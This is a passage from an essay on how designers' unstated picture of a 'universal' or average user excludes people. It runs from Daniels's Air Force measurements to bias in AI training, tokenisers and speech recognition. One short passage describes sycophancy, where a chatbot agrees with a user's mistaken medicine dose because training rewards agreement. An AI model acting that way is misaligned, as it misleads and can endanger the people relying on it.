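The participants in these experiments did not design anything, however. Sim and colleagues argue that designers imagine a user at the start of their work, so their assumptions will influence what follows. That is plausible, but a designer who pictures a man wearing a health watch may still remember that some wearers will be pregnant, and colleagues and testers can object if she forgets. The expert groups also did not specifically cover user-experience specialists, whose job includes knowing who the users are. The first image of a user may also be fairly easy to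 correct. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, computer science undergraduates considered a wider range of users after reading examples of overlooked groups and a prompt to think about them. To find out whether the default persona survives into finished products, researchers would need to follow the same designers from the first sketch to the launch.

### The average

Designers can use a large survey of people's measurements instead of relying on themselves or on a stereotype. But they still have to turn the survey into a product, and the easiest way is to design for a person who is average in every measurement.

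Daniels (1952), a first lieutenant in the US Air Force, explained in *The "Average Man"?* why designing for the average man fails. He began with a doorway. If a door is exactly as high as the average man is tall, about half of all men have to stoop. If it is high enough for a man of 6 feet 1 inch, 95 per cent of the Air Force can walk through upright. The average is a poor guide for one dimension, and Daniels went on to show that it is much worse for several.

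He had body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel from a 1950 survey, and he picked ten measurements that are useful for designing clothes. He admitted that any definition of "average" would be arbitrary, and he counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if the man's value was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. The standard deviation measures how widely values spread, and in a bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean.

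Daniels described his band as the middle 25 or 30 per cent. In an exactly bell-shaped distribution it would hold about 24 per cent, but he rounded the limits to whole centimetres, which usually widened the band. The share of men who counted as average therefore ranged from 24 per cent for the waist to 42 per cent for the neck, where a centimetre makes a big difference. Men from about 174 to 178 centimetres tall counted as average in height.

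He went through the ten measurements in order, and at each one he dropped the men who fell outside the band. The last column of the table gives the number of men who would have remained if the measurements were unrelated.

| Measurement | Men average on this one | Men average on all so far | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 | 1,055 | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 1,023 | 302 | 266 |
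| Sleeve length | 1,253 | 143 | 82 |
| Crotch height | 1,105 | 73 | 22 |
| Torso circumference | 1,093 | 28 | 6 |
| Hip circumference | 1,113 | 12 | 1.6 |
| Neck circumference | 1,713 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Waist circumference | 990 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Thigh circumference | 1,114 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Crotch length | 1,008 | 0 | 0.01 |

None of the 4,063 men was average on all ten measurements, and only 143, or 3.5 per cent, were average on the first three. Daniels also looked at a hundred measurements of one of the two men who had lasted until the final step. Only 62 were in the middle 40 per cent of the population, while 29 were below that range and nine were above it.

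Multiplication explains most of this. Suppose that "average" means the middle 30 per cent, so that 0.3 of the men pass on any one measurement. If the measurements are unrelated to one another, 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the men will pass on the first two. The proportion falls to 0.3³ = 0.027 after three measurements, which would be about 110 of Daniels's men, and to 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, after ten. The Air Force would have had to measure around 170,000 men to expect to find one who was average on all ten.

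Daniels found more men at each of the middle steps than multiplying the proportions would predict, because body measurements are correlated. Tall men, for instance, tend to have long arms. Of the 302 men who were average in height and chest, 47 per cent also had average sleeves, compared with 31 per cent of the whole sample. If all ten measurements were perfectly correlated, roughly a quarter of the men would be average on all ten, because a man who was average on one would be average on the rest.

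Real bodies are much closer to the other extreme, because even a strong correlation between two measurements does little to raise the share of people who fall within a narrow band on both. Suppose arm length and height have a correlation of 0.7, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Among men of exactly average height, arm length will still vary by √(1 − 0.7²), or 71 per cent, of its usual spread. About 33 per cent of these men will fall inside Daniels's band for arm length, compared with 24 per cent of all men.

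With correlation, finding nobody was partly a matter of luck, and a larger sample might have included an average man or two. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise on newer data, with a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations. Three of 6,068 US military personnel were average on all ten measurements, and none of 2,391 civilians from North America and Europe. Three in 6,068 is about eighty times the rate that multiplication alone gives, but still only one person in 2,000. (Pettys-Baker and colleagues work out from this that the world might hold 387 million average people. The correct figure is about 3.9 million.)

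All three were men, and no woman in the military sample got past the sixth measurement. The sample had two men for every woman, so its averages were closer to men's measurements than to women's. An average can therefore favour one group, even when people calculate it carefully, because that group supplied more of the data.

Daniels's report was about clothing and does not mention plane crashes. He mentioned cockpits only to say that measurements chosen for their layout would have given much the same result. In a popular version of the story, however, he solved a wave of crashes by showing that cockpits designed for the average pilot fitted no pilot. Pettys-Baker and colleagues repeat this version, including a figure of seventeen crashes on the worst day, and credit Todd Rose's book *The End of Average* (2015).

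One fair objection is that Daniels set a test hardly anybody could pass, because it required people to fall within a narrow range on all ten measurements. A man can wear a shirt comfortably without having an average neck, because clothes, like most products, have some give. Daniels showed that hardly anyone is average in everything, but that doesn't mean a product built on averages fits nobody.

The same multiplication also applies to products with generous limits. If a cockpit suits the middle 90 per cent of pilots on each of ten unrelated measurements, it suits only 0.9¹⁰ of them, about 35 per cent, on all ten. A designer who checks each measurement separately will see 90 per cent each time and may never learn that the cockpit doesn't fully suit the other 65 per cent.

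Correlation between a product's demands affects both how many people it excludes and how hard it is to include them. Suppose a railway ticket machine makes six demands, such as reading the screen, reaching it and owning a bank card, each of which 95 per cent of passengers can meet. If the demands are unrelated, about 26 per cent of passengers will fail at least one, and most of those will fail only one. If the same people fail all six, only 5 per cent of passengers can't use the machine, but removing any one obstacle still won't let them buy a ticket. Reality will lie somewhere in between, since an old man with poor eyesight is also more likely than most to need extra time and to prefer cash.

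Daniels recommended designing for a range of sizes. For products that depend on several dimensions, he offered custom calculations from his laboratory and gave a telephone number to call.

The idea of an average user can also be useful. Savolainen and Hyysalo describe research by Johnson on an online game whose developers received many requests from several very vocal groups of players. The developers thought of an average user to remind themselves of the players who weren't writing to them. This differs from using an average to set a measurement, such as the length of a sleeve.

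### Other users in design

Several other terms are easily confused with the universal user. A target user belongs to a group that a firm has chosen to serve. An ideal user behaves as the designers would like. For the solar kit, that meant an owner who never touched the wires. A persona is an invented individual with a name, an age and a life, whom designers keep in mind as they work. Alan Cooper, who popularised personas in 1999, based his on research with real users. A default persona, by contrast, comes to mind without anybody inventing it on purpose.

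The universal user differs from all of these because nobody has described it. The table shows how each kind of user might affect the ticket machine.

| Kind of user | Who it is | On a ticket machine | How it can mislead designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal user | Supposedly anybody. The traits come unnoticed from the designers, a stereotype or an average | "The passenger" | Nobody checks the traits, because nobody has listed them |
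| Average user | Someone with the mean or middle value of each measured trait | Needs 25 seconds to buy a ticket, so the screen waits 25 seconds | About half of all passengers run out of time, and, as Daniels found, hardly anyone is average in everything |
| Target user | A member of a group that the firm has chosen | A commuter who buys the same peak ticket every morning | The machine may not suit other passengers, but the firm has made its choice openly, so people can dispute it |
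| Ideal user | Someone who does what the designers would like | Knows the right fare, never goes back a step and pays by card | Designers treat ordinary behaviour as a mistake |
| Persona | An invented but specific individual, preferably based on research | Ines, 71, who visits her daughter twice a year and likes to pay cash | One person cannot represent everyone, and Turner and Turner warn that personas based on intuition are more likely to be stereotypes |

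## When an unstated norm excludes people unfairly

Every product leaves somebody out, and often nobody has done anything wrong. A book of advanced piano studies is useless to beginners, but its publisher hasn't wronged them. The ticket machine seems different because a passenger who can't use it may not be able to travel. Explaining the difference requires describing the ways a product can fail people, then arguing when such a failure is unfair.

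### Degrees of exclusion

Some people cannot use a product at all, others need help, and others manage alone but only with extra work. People who choose not to use it count as excluded only if they stay away because of what it demands.

| Degree | At the ticket machine | In the sales records |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot use it | A blind woman alone on the platform finds only flat glass | Nothing |
| Can use it with help | A stranger presses the buttons while she reads out her PIN | An ordinary sale |
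| Can use it with extra work | A man who reads slowly starts three times because the screen times out | An ordinary sale after two abandoned ones |
| Chooses not to use it | A man who once paid a penalty for buying the wrong ticket now drives | Nothing |

The rail company could not tell from its sales that anything was wrong, though abandoned attempts to buy tickets might have shown it. The degrees of exclusion also don't measure how much people mind. The blind woman gets her ticket by telling a stranger her PIN, but she might reasonably prefer to miss the train.

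People can also lose access to a product they once used. The sociologist Sally Wyatt's *Non-Users Also Matter* (2003) questioned the usual assumption that people who adopt a technology keep using it. Granjon's *Le « non-usage » de l'internet* (2010) summarises four types of people who do not use the Internet, which Wyatt had identified with Graham Thomas and Tiziana Terranova. Resisters have never used it because they don't want to, and rejecters have stopped by choice. The excluded have never had access because they lack a connection or money, and the expelled have stopped against their will.

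Wyatt's "excluded" are a narrower group than the people in the table, who reach the machine but cannot use it. Her "expelled" category is a useful addition because products change. A ticket machine that stops taking cash expels passengers who have used it for years. The 1994 redesign of De Digitale Stad would have expelled residents with old computers if the designers had not kept a text version.

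It is hard to tell whether people chose to stop using a technology or were excluded from it. Researchers usually ask them why they gave it up. In work by James Katz and Philip Aspden that Granjon reviews, former Internet users under twenty mostly mentioned a lack of interest or loss of access, while older ones mentioned difficulty and cost. Granjon objects that such research assumes people have rationally assessed their own needs. Someone who finds a technology hard to use may well say it doesn't interest them, especially if the difficulty embarrasses them. According to the Benton Institute's *What do you mean, you don’t use the Internet?*, being offline carries a stigma, and non-users increasingly give a lack of skills or interest as a reason.

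Granjon's own study shows how much such research can miss. He interviewed 24 non-users at home, most of them clerical or manual workers, and recruited about three quarters of them through posters in social housing lobbies. Many others refused to be interviewed, including people who thought they had nothing to say about something they didn't do. He therefore heard only from people who could explain why they were offline. He also warns against treating everyone who stays offline as deficient, since some deliberately refuse to go online.

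A reasonable test is whether the person would still stay away if the product dropped the demand they find difficult. Someone who found nothing on New Topia worth their time would have left anyway, so the service had not excluded them. The man who now drives would probably come back if the machine offered him only valid tickets.

### Misfits

In a 2011 article, the American disability scholar Rosemarie Garland-Thomson described a misfit as a bad match between a body and its surroundings, like a square peg in a round hole. Nothing is wrong with the peg or the hole alone. A wheelchair user misfits at a flight of stairs and fits in the lift beside it, although her body is the same in both places. Garland-Thomson added that people who fit seldom notice it, a comfortable state she called "material anonymity".

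Garland-Thomson was writing about disability, but her idea of the misfit also applies to a card reader and a passenger without a bank account. Changing either side can remove the misfit, since the passenger could open an account or the company could add a coin slot. The idea doesn't settle which of them should change. A six-foot-four man misfits in a low doorway and a beginner misfits with difficult piano studies, but only the man has much of a complaint.

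### The argument

The case for calling some misfits unfair has four steps.

1. Every product presupposes that its user has certain abilities, possessions and knowledge.
2. When designers do not state what they presuppose, it follows whoever they happen to have in mind.
3. People without the presupposed traits bear a cost, such as lost time, lost privacy or going without.
4. The cost is unfair when the product gives access to something people need, the missing trait is irrelevant to the product's purpose, and a workable alternative exists.

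The conclusion is that designers should state what they presuppose and test it on people who may not fit.

Stating an unfair requirement does not make it fair. A tax office that openly limited its service to smartphone owners would treat everyone else just as badly as one that left the requirement unstated. But stating a requirement matters because it lets people check and dispute it. Designers who list and test their assumptions may still decide, with good reason, to leave some people out.

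### Design and use

James Stewart and Robin Williams criticized the emphasis on designers in their 2005 chapter "The Wrong Trousers?". They used the term "design fallacy" for the belief that designers can meet people's needs mainly by building ever more knowledge about users into a product. Redström (2006) likewise wrote that when products failed to win acceptance, the design community largely attributed this to not knowing enough about people and responded with more methods for studying them.

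Critics of this habit point out that much of what makes a technology work happens after people have started using it. Voß and Procter described a computer system that was still being developed while in daily use. In the 1980s James Fleck found that industrial robots, which were supposed to suit any factory, needed further development at each site, which neither the vendors nor their customers had expected. In *Method Matters in the Social Study of Technology*, Hyysalo, Pollock and Williams draw on about twenty years of long-running studies of this sort. They report that developers who manage to fix mechanically what users will do are "rather exceptional". More often developers also try to entice people, watch how they respond and change the product. If so, what people need to do to use a product at its launch may be a poor guide to what they will need to do five years later, and careful testing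 beforehand may be wasted effort.

The objection is strong against the view that a good enough study of users can settle a design permanently. Savolainen and Hyysalo add that people's needs and circumstances keep changing, partly because of the technology around them. But only people who can use a product take part in adapting it, so a passenger who cannot get past the opening screen will never show the rail company a clever way to use the fare menu.

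Hyysalo and colleagues supply some evidence for this reply, although they don't use it that way. They describe how software vendors detach a product from the needs of particular customers so that it will sell more widely, and how existing users' needs may then get lower priority. Vendors also involve users in working out which of many conflicting requests should become general features, a task that Hyysalo and colleagues call "cacophony management". Those users are already customers, so the process leaves out the needs of people who never became customers.

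Adapting a product also takes work, and for some people, such as Susan Leigh Star, who scraped the onions off her hamburgers, that work is the burden at issue. The objection does mean that testing should continue after launch, and it is a reason to make products that people can alter. A longer wire and a standard plug would have helped the owners of Akrich's solar kit more than another survey.

A related doubt is whether unstated assumptions follow whoever designers have in mind. Savolainen and Hyysalo list other sources for a picture of the user, including bought-in components, programming tools, regulations, business models and the conventions of a type of product. Some pictures circulate through a whole industry and the press. A team that installs a ready-made payment page adopts its assumptions about the user without having imagined anybody. This correction is fair, and the second step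 should also allow for borrowed assumptions. The argument still holds, because it requires only that nobody chose the traits deliberately. But a company that only trains its designers to notice their own biases will miss the assumptions that came with the components.

### Money and schooling

Granjon thinks that talk of a "digital divide" gets the order of events wrong, because the people whom governments call digitally disadvantaged are usually socially disadvantaged first. Studies he reviews have linked non-use to low income, little schooling, limited social connections, old age and being a single parent. In his view, policies that treat being offline as a new kind of inequality do not address its older causes.

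Green (2021), in the special journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action*, similarly criticised the ethics programmes of technology companies and universities for their "myopic focus" on individual engineers and on design. In the issue's editorial, he and Kathy Pham wrote that many of the problems are less about technology than about wider social and political injustice. On this view, improving a form does not reduce a claimant's poverty.

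That is true, but the claimant was just as poor when she could fill in a paper form at the local office. Her poverty and the online form together now stop her from claiming, and removing either would help. Changing the form is usually much quicker than changing the distribution of income, and the people in charge of the form have no power over incomes.

The objection does limit what we should expect from better design. Granjon cites research by Paul DiMaggio and Eszter Hargittai, who found that the online activities most likely to improve people's circumstances were very unevenly spread among those already online. Getting someone past a login screen may therefore do little to improve their circumstances. In some cases, money for a new interface would also do more good as a broadband subsidy.

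Green's complaint also bears on who should act. A minister or manager looking at the cost of offices probably made the benefits form the only way to claim, and the form's designer may have had no say. Ministers and managers should therefore also have to state their assumptions. The designer's part is to tell them what the form requires, preferably before they close the offices.

### The cost of small groups

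Serving a small group can cost a lot per person. Suppose 100,000 people a year claim a benefit, 4,000 of them cannot manage the online form, and a telephone line for them would cost £200,000 a year. That is £50 for each person who needs the line, or £2 per claimant, which is hard to call unworkable if the benefit is worth £3,000 a year. If only four people needed the line, it would cost £50,000 per person, and the office should send somebody to visit them instead.

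Whether an alternative is workable thus depends on how many people need it, how much they could lose and whether there is a cheaper way to reach them. The office's budget also leaves out the time people lose. If each of the 4,000 spends half a day finding someone to help, together they lose 2,000 days a year, which no one records. Several small groups can also add up to a large one, as they do when the ticket machine's six demands are unrelated.

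The objection that inclusion is too expensive is sometimes right. Two people who make a puzzle game in their spare time do not have to translate it into every language, and nobody loses much if they don't. Fairness as defined in the argument doesn't require designers to include everyone whatever the expense, and laws in many countries set their own limits on what is reasonable. But a team cannot know whether inclusion is too expensive if it has never counted the people it leaves out.

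### When needs conflict

At a pedestrian crossing, a kerb ten centimetres high stops most wheelchair users. If the council lowers it to the level of the road, they can cross, but a blind person who uses the kerb's edge to tell where the pavement ends may step into the traffic without knowing it.

At lowered kerbs, many towns lay bumpy paving that blind people can feel underfoot or with a cane. This resolves most of the conflict, but the bumps can hurt people with arthritic feet and jolt people in wheelchairs. Blind people may miss bumps that are too shallow, so the height is a compromise.

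Software can often avoid such conflicts because it can take a different form for each person. Someone with poor eyesight can switch to white text on black, while a colleague who finds that combination dazzling keeps the ordinary screen. But people can use a setting only if they know it exists and can find it on a screen they cannot yet read comfortably. As Star warned, there will also be people whom none of the options suit.

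Conflicts can also arise within a group that designers treat as uniform. Rommes and colleagues recall in *Methods for Intervention* that working-class women and women of African descent criticised feminists for having white middle-class women in mind. They ask how designers can speak for a marginalised group at all, and they warn that even very careful feminist design can create new inequalities, because many other people affect the result. A committee that consults one wheelchair user about a crossing faces the same difficulty, since that person may not speak for other wheelchair users.

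The argument still holds, because it counts a disadvantage as unfair only if a workable alternative exists. If a council has asked both groups, tried the bumps and found nothing that serves everyone, then whoever loses out is more unlucky than wronged. The council still has to decide which group that will be, and it should probably give most weight to the people with the most to lose. A blind pedestrian who walks into traffic loses more than a wheelchair user who has to go thirty metres to another crossing. If the next crossing is a kilometre away, the choice is much harder.

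### Three cases

An online-only benefits form meets every condition for unfairness. People need the money. Entitlement depends on things like income, illness or the number of children, not on owning a computer or being able to upload a photograph of a payslip. Benefit offices relied on telephone, paper and face-to-face claims for decades, so these alternatives are workable.

Many claimants can get help with the online form from a librarian or a relative, but they then have to share private details such as an illness, a debt or their bank account. Some will decide not to claim, and the office can easily count them as people who did not want the money. The objection about unequal incomes is weakest here, since people often claim because they lack money. It is unfair to make the online form the only way to claim. The form is convenient for most claimants, and this argument is no reason to withdraw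 it.

Many websites try to keep out automated programs by making visitors pick out the traffic lights in a grid of photographs. Blind people fail this test, so requiring sight undermines its purpose, which is to distinguish humans from programs. Website owners usually defend this exclusion as necessary for security, but software can now solve many of these puzzles, so the test also lets in some of the programs it is meant to block.

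There are alternatives to visual CAPTCHAs, but each has its own requirements. A spoken version helps many blind people, but not those who are also deaf, and background noise or an unfamiliar language can make it hard for anyone to use. A website can also limit how many requests each visitor makes, or e-mail a code to people who have an e-mail account. Offering more than one of these options is often fairest.

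How much the failure matters depends on the page behind the test. Being unable to book a doctor's appointment is much worse than being unable to join a forum about model trains. The company that writes the test cannot know which pages other people will put behind it, and the owner of a surgery's website may have added it with a single click. The website then takes on the company's assumptions about users, and each party can easily suppose that the other has checked them. The company should assume that some of those pages matter a great deal, and staff at the surgery should try to book an appointment without looking at the screen.

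A flight simulator for trained pilots requires far more of its users than either of the others. They have to read dozens of instruments, know the procedures and reach the controls from a fixed seat. This excludes almost everybody, but almost nobody has grounds for complaint. The simulator is for practising flying a particular aircraft, so it should require users to know the instruments, and a version that anybody could fly would be a different product. The makers have also said who it is for.

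If a flight simulator's seat and pedals copy those of the real aircraft, a short pilot who cannot fully reach the pedals has a complaint against the people who designed the cockpit, not against the simulator. Moving the simulator's seat and pedals would make the training worse, and she would meet the same problem in the air.

But a flight simulator also has an instructor, who sits behind the pilot and sets up engine failures and bad weather on a separate screen. Instructors are often retired pilots, and some of them stopped flying because their eyesight no longer met the medical standard. If the makers gave that screen small print and red and green warnings because "our users are pilots", they have excluded people for poor eyesight, which has nothing to do with teaching. Larger type and a way of marking the warnings besides color would cost very little.

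## The assumed user in AI training data and models

Tali Otmani argues that AI tools exclude disabled students at three levels. The online text that models learn from contains too little about the experience of disability. In the architecture, developers built the models' categories around minimal accessibility standards, which do not reflect the variety of people's needs. Some disabled students also struggle with the interface, the screens and chat boxes they use.

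The claim about data has a clear technical meaning. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across billions of sentences, so it will usually do worse on subjects that few of those sentences mention. The claim about architecture is less clear, because accessibility standards deal with things like the contrast between text and background on a web page, and nothing inside a language model corresponds to them. The claim makes more sense if "architecture" covers whatever developers decide about a model apart from its data, such as the kind of error it learns to reduce or the component that detects speech. These choices could exclude people even if the data covered everyone.

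The article cites no study for the three levels. The nearest support is a review it cites just beforehand, *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025). The review searched 423 publications and marked 175 instances of harm to disabled people in the 76 that discussed it in detail. Most of the 76 appeared between 2019 and 2023, so the systems they describe are several generations old.

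Some of these studies looked at how models depict disabled people. In 2023, Gadiraju and colleagues found that a chatbot wrote stories in which disabled characters were helpless or had superhuman abilities, and in which the ideal ending was to get rid of the disability. It left out people with invisible disabilities even when users asked for them. Mack and colleagues found in 2024 that image generators often used a wheelchair to signal disability. This is partly understandable, because a picture has to make a disability visible and depression is hard to draw. The chatbot didn't have that constraint, since a story can simply mention that a character has depression.

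Other studies in the review found that software for filtering abusive comments was more likely to label a sentence toxic if it mentioned a disability, especially a mental illness. The software probably learned to associate such words with abuse because they often appear in insults, so it also flags comments by people who use them to describe themselves. A Deaf streamer told researchers that a platform had banned her livestream after she showed her middle finger, which was how she signed the words "middle finger".

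None of this shows which level is at fault. The chatbot's stories resemble popular films and novels, which suggests that the training text is the cause, but people's preferences in a later stage of training may also have shaped them. To find out, researchers would have to change only the data and compare the results. They have done this for speech recognition, where changing the data made a large difference.

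### Training on the average

Developers usually train a model by adjusting it to minimize its average error over all the training examples. This can produce an assumed user even if nobody had one in mind.

Suppose a system has to give every user the same numerical answer. Group A makes up 90 per cent of users, and their best answer is 0. Group B makes up the other 10 per cent, and their best answer is 1. If error is the square of the distance from the best answer, then an answer x has an average error of 0.9x² + 0.1(1 − x)². A system that minimises this average will answer 0.1, where the slope, 1.8x − 0.2(1 − x), is zero. The error is then 0.1² = 0.01 for A and 0.9² = 0.81 for B.

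| What the developers do | Answer | Error for A | Error for B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the average squared error | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Do the same after half of B has left | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Minimise the average distance instead of its square | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Minimise the worst-served group's error | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An answer of 0.1 is best for nobody, just as nobody was Daniels's average man, but it suits A almost perfectly. When half of B gives up and the developers retrain the system, the error for those who remain in B rises, yet the average error falls from 0.09 to 0.05. A company that watches only the average will conclude that its product has improved. If the developers minimise plain distance instead, B has no influence on the answer, because any step towards B adds more error for the 90 per cent than it removes for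 the 10 per cent.

Developers could instead make the worst-served group's error as small as possible. The answer is then 0.5, with an error of 0.25 for both groups. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) connects this rule to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair arrangement does as much as possible for the worst-off group, and acknowledges the common objection that his principle is extremely cautious. In this example, nine people accept an error 25 times as large so that a tenth person's error can fall by about two thirds. That might be reasonable for a system that transcribes emergency calls but not for one that suggests songs.

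The same error can also harm some users more than others. Wang and colleagues found that people with sensory disabilities often cannot check what a system tells them. A sighted person who gets a wrong description of a photograph can see the mistake, but a blind person may act on it.

The example assumes that the system gives everyone the same answer. If the input shows which group a person belongs to, and B has supplied enough examples, the system can learn to answer 0 for A and 1 for B, and minimising the average error does no harm. A stutter is audible in a recording, so a speech recogniser could in principle treat stuttered and fluent speech differently. A typed question often contains no sign of what kind of answer the person needs, which makes a compromise answer hard to avoid.

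### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues gave an early mathematical account of what happens when badly served users leave and developers retrain the model on those who remain. In this account, a group's size in the next round is its current size times the share who stay, plus new arrivals. The larger the model's error on a group, the smaller the share who stay.

The simplest example from Hashimoto and colleagues has two groups of equal size, with best answers of −1 and 1. The answer that minimises average error is 0, which treats the groups identically, but this balance is unstable. If one group reaches 51 per cent, the answer moves slightly towards it, so slightly more of its members stay, and the answer moves again. With the researchers' figures, the imbalance grows by about a tenth each round, until the system serves one group almost perfectly and the other very badly.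 They also simulated a system that sorted items into two classes and was at first equally accurate for both groups. In most runs, accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds.

They then tested a remedy on people. They built simple autocomplete systems from 366,361 tweets, varying the share of tweets in African-American English from 10 to 90 per cent. Half of the systems were trained to minimise average error, and the others used distributionally robust optimisation, which ignores examples with small errors and gives extra weight to those with large ones. Developers using this method need to know roughly how small the smallest group might be, but not who belongs to which group.

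A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, then rated it and reported whether they would keep using it. For tweets in African-American English, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70 to 85 per cent. Scores for standard English fell only slightly, a much smaller loss for the majority than in the worked example. The researchers assigned the tweets, so the workers did not necessarily speak the dialect, and the long-term effects were simulated.

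A weakness of the method is that it singles out examples with large errors, which may come from faulty recordings or someone deliberately entering nonsense as well as from a neglected minority. Hashimoto and colleagues also advise against using it for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the group it protects may not be one that has suffered discrimination.

Later researchers kept the idea that errors drive people away. *Asymptotically Fair Participation in Machine Learning Models* (2023) assumes that people decide whether to stay based on how well the model worked for them, and looks for a sequence of models that keeps participation fair in the long run. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that repeated retraining can stabilize with one group almost entirely gone. A system may therefore stop changing because the people it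 failed have left, much as the 1994 survey of De Digitale Stad missed anyone who had given up on the modem.

All of this assumes that people can stop using a system that works badly for them. Someone who has to use a speech recogniser to reach the benefits office will probably keep using it, however badly it works. Their recordings then remain in the data, so the gap need not widen, but they have to deal with its errors for longer.

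Tali Otmani describes a second loop, in which models trained on unrepresentative text produce more of it, and later models learn from the result. The article cites Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) on how variety declines when models learn from text that other models wrote. But that study found that models avoid the decline if developers keep the original human text and add the new text to it. That would preserve whatever variety the human text had, but it wouldn't supply missing experiences of disability.

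### Pooled preferences

After a chatbot has learned from text, its developers usually train it further on people's preferences. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

A common formula gives the probability that a rater prefers answer X to answer Y as 1/(1 + e^−(x − y)), where x and y are the answers' scores. Suppose someone asks how to restart a boiler, and X is short and uses technical terms while Y explains each step in plain words. If 90 per cent of raters pick X, its score will be about 2.2 points higher than Y's, since ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. The chatbot then learns to give answers like X to everyone. Developers normally penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour, so answers like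 Y may still appear occasionally, but people who prefer them will rarely get them.

The scores also leave out how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose the 90 per cent would rate X at 8 out of 10 and Y at 7.5, while the others, who can't follow X, would rate it at 1 and Y at 8. Y has the higher average rating, 7.55 against 7.3, but loses the comparison by nine votes to one because each choice counts the same, however strong the preference. Pooled choices can therefore serve a minority even worse than averaging the ratings would.

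Developers could ask raters how strong their preferences are, or train separate reward models for different groups. Both cost more, and the second requires someone to define the groups. The choice of raters also matters. If none of them struggle with technical terms, the answer that people who do would prefer gets no votes.

Some developers use a model instead of people to judge answers. Tali Otmani summarises work by Ye and colleagues (2024), who identified twelve biases in such judges. The judges tended to prefer longer answers, even when the extra sentences were redundant, and answers with references, even false ones. They rated an angry answer lower than a calm one with the same content. People whose writing doesn't fit these preferences, perhaps because their academic tradition values brevity, would do worse with such a judge, though developers have since replaced the 2024 models.

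A chatbot can also give two people different answers to the same question, because its answers depend on how they write and what they mention about themselves. A misspelt question about chest pain may get a vaguer reply than a well-written one if misspelt questions in the training text mostly came with poor replies. Researchers can test for this by asking the same factual questions after different introductions, such as one from a physics teacher in Boston and one from someone who left school at twelve and is still learning English. If accuracy differs consistently, the introduction must be the cause.

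Ye and colleagues showed how such a difference might arise. Their judges' scores changed when an answer mentioned an identity such as "woman" or "refugee". But judging an answer is a different task from writing one, so this is only indirect evidence about the help people get.

The same model behaviour can serve some people worse than others. Tali Otmani discusses sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the user's views, which comes from training that rewards agreement. If a chatbot agrees with a mistaken dose of medicine, a nurse will probably notice the error, but someone with little schooling may well take the dose.

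### How software cuts up text

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into pieces from a fixed list. Developers commonly build this list from a large sample of text. They start with single bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and repeatedly join the two pieces that most often occur side by side until the list is full.

Because the method is efficient overall, it favours languages that are common in the sample. A joined piece that shortens an English word with a million occurrences is added to the list long before one that shortens a Welsh word with two thousand. Some scripts also start at a disadvantage, because the usual encoding uses one byte for an unaccented Latin letter and three for a character of the script used for Hindi.

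A message might therefore come to 100 pieces in English and 300 in another language. If a company charges by the piece, the second version costs three times as much. A model can handle only a limited number of pieces at once, so it can fit only a third as much text in that language. It also writes one piece at a time, so its reply takes about three times as long. The chatbot will seem slow, expensive and forgetful to speakers of that language, who see no explanation on the screen.

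Developers can balance the sample or lengthen the list of pieces, but they have to do so before they train the model. If they change the list afterwards, the model has to learn much about each piece again. It is hard to tell how much the cutting of text itself harms the quality of answers, because the languages it disadvantages usually have less training text as well.

### Speech that recognisers do not expect

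The evidence on speech recognition is better, partly because its mistakes are easy to count. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number the person said. In 2018 Hashimoto and colleagues already described it as well known that recognisers made more mistakes with minority accents, and Wang and colleagues cite research from 2021 on recognisers' poorer performance for Black Americans.

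Current speech recognition systems get fewer than 5 per cent of words wrong on typical speech. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial services on speech from eight people with dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speaking. The speakers had cerebral palsy or ALS, a degenerative nerve disease. The services, tested over two days in September 2025, were four ordinary speech recognisers and four general models that accept sound as well as text.

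| Dysarthria | Speakers | Recordings | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 195 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 253 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 284 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

Speech recognition worked about as well for people with mild dysarthria as for everyone else. For severe dysarthria, even the best service got half the words wrong, which makes dictation more or less useless. The general models sometimes drifted into languages other than English. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe the English word for word reduced its error rate on severe dysarthria from 60 to 53 per cent.

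One company also sold a medical version of its recogniser, which got 23.8 per cent of words wrong on moderate dysarthria, against 21.8 per cent for the standard version. Alsayegh and Masood suggest that the company had tuned it for medical vocabulary, which would help doctors more than patients. The difference in errors is small, but the company does seem to have assumed that the speaker would be a doctor.

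With so few speakers, the table is only a rough guide. The average error rate among the four people with severe dysarthria ranged from 49 to 78 per cent. The recordings came from head-mounted microphones, which pick up less noise than a phone on a kitchen table.

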